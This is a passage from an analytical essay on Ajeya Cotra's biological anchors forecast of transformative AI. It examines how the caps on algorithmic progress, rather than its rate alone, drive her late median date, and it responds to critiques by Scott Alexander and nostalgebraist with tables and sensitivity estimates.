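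Crox's 2.5 fits the models' inputs better. Davidson assumed that spending on computing hardware would grow 19% a year as a share of the world economy, that the fraction of it used for training would grow 55%, and that the economy itself would grow 3%. Together these give 1.9-fold growth. Software multiplies this by about 1.24, for a total of 2.4, and slowly improving chips account for the rest of the 2.5. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onwards give 1.9-fold growth in physical compute and a 1.2- to 1.4-fold gain from algorithms, or 2.3- to 2.6-fold overall. The 3.6 may reflect the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. It also matches the figure for Epoch AI's physical compute in the same table, so it could be a copying error.

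### Whether the rate alone explains Cotra's late date

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's work in 2026 to explain why Cotra's median now looks about twenty years too late. In his view, she was close on spending and chip prices, and her big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by 200%. He thinks correcting this one parameter would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. He attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates and mentions neither the caps nor the lower requirement.

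His diagnosis of the rate is reasonable, but his conclusion about Cotra's forecast doesn't follow from it. Even at Cotra's slow rates, algorithmic progress reaches five of her six caps by 2052, the model's median date, and comes within 0.2 OOM of the sixth. A faster rate, whether threefold or a hundredfold a year, can therefore barely lower the requirements for 2052, so the probability for that year and the median date hardly change. If algorithmic progress starts in 2025 instead of 2020, a faster rate moves the median perhaps a year earlier.

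The table shows the effect on the three anchors whose caps bind. It uses Cotra's 2020 projections for spending and chip prices and each anchor's median requirement, and it assumes that algorithmic progress stops abruptly at the cap.

| Anchor | Cotra's rate and cap | 3-fold a year, Cotra's cap | Cotra's rate, no cap | 3-fold a year, no cap | Algorithmic gain in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
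| Medium-horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2042 | 2032 | 6 OOM |
| Long-horizon | 2063 | 2063 | 2054 | 2037 | 8 OOM |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2065 | 2041 | 10 OOM |

If the caps are also removed, Alexander's claim holds up rather well, and the medium-horizon anchor gives a date within a couple of years of 2030. But these dates require 6 to 10 orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement, at least twice what Cotra allowed. Anyone who accepts that the rate was the main problem is therefore also assuming that improvement can go well beyond Cotra's caps, and the measurements behind the faster rate provide little support for that assumption.

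Intermediate cases are easy to estimate because, once algorithms have reached the new caps, adding 1 OOM to every cap has the same effect as adding 1 OOM of physical compute in every year. With the threefold rate, raising every cap by 1 OOM moves the model's overall median from 2052 to about 2045, and raising every cap by 3 OOM moves it to about 2036.

Alexander also suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the weak parameter in advance, if Cotra had used probability distributions for the rate of algorithmic progress and for chip prices. Hobbhahn had similarly complained in 2022 that fixed values for these inputs made the model overconfident. Alexander's suggestion is sound, but the analysis would have needed to vary the cap as well. Varying the halving time alone would have produced a modest spread in the late dates and made algorithmic progress look unimportant.

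The debate over Cotra's model seems to have conflated the cap with the halving time. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of her work, paraphrases an imaginary exchange in which Open Philanthropy defends the model. Its spokesman says that the model isn't very sensitive to the term for algorithmic progress, and that critics can set the term to some crazy high value and see for themselves. That is true of the halving time but not of the cap, which was the relevant number because the critics' point was that someone might find a radically better method.

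*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes that one bad parameter spoiled an otherwise good forecast. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it works longer on each answer. GPT-5 probably used at most about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. If test-time compute produced some of the gain, recent estimates that include reasoning models overstate algorithmic progress. The threefold figure is less affected because its data end in 2023, before developers used test-time compute on a large scale.

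The post's criticism of method also applies to the caps. Multiplying several rough guesses works well when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give a result within a factor of five. But if one guess is wrong by many OOM, its error outweighs the errors in the others, however careful the others were. Cotra's medium-horizon cap is 3 OOM, and the middle of Forethought's range is 11 OOM. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but even a fraction of the difference would outweigh any plausible mistake about chip prices in 2030.

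### The objection that a few parameters carry the forecast

The blogger nostalgebraist had argued earlier that the results of Cotra's elaborate model mostly followed from an assumption about Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computation. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers can afford the computation required by any of the anchors. He made a similar point about her thinly researched forecast of algorithmic progress, and complained that she had put her effort into the wrong inputs.

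Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, because transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before the trend ends, but right that one or two weakly supported numbers determined the result. That seems fair. The anchors are the elaborate part of Cotra's work, yet Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the model's output.

To support his point, nostalgebraist varied how much cheaper chips could become, and his results are the closest thing to a published test of the caps. With no improvement in chips, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. That chance rose by 6 or 7 percentage points per OOM of improvement, to 52% at about 3 OOM, 66% at about 5, and 78% at the roughly 7 OOM that Cotra expected.

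The same figure should apply to the caps. Algorithms reach the cap by 2100 under every anchor, and the crossing condition multiplies physical compute by the algorithmic gain, so an extra OOM of either has the same effect. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gives a reason to expect an effect of about this size. Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 OOM, and probability spread evenly over 20 OOM comes to 5 percentage points per OOM.

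Cotra's caps average about 3 orders of magnitude when weighted by the probability she gave each anchor. Algorithmic progress therefore contributes roughly 20 percentage points of the 78% probability by 2100, and setting every cap to zero would leave a little under 60%. Raising the caps would change the probability less than lowering them, because Cotra kept 3% outside her six anchors, which limits the probability to 97%.

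An effect of 6 or 7 points per OOM is modest, and a critic of nostalgebraist can fairly call 7 OOM an implausibly wide range for the future price of chips. Physics limits how cheap computation can get, and decades of industry data make a sudden halt in price declines unlikely. Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger when applied to the cap on algorithms, because no comparable evidence limits how high or low that cap could be, and Forethought's range alone is 10 OOM wide.
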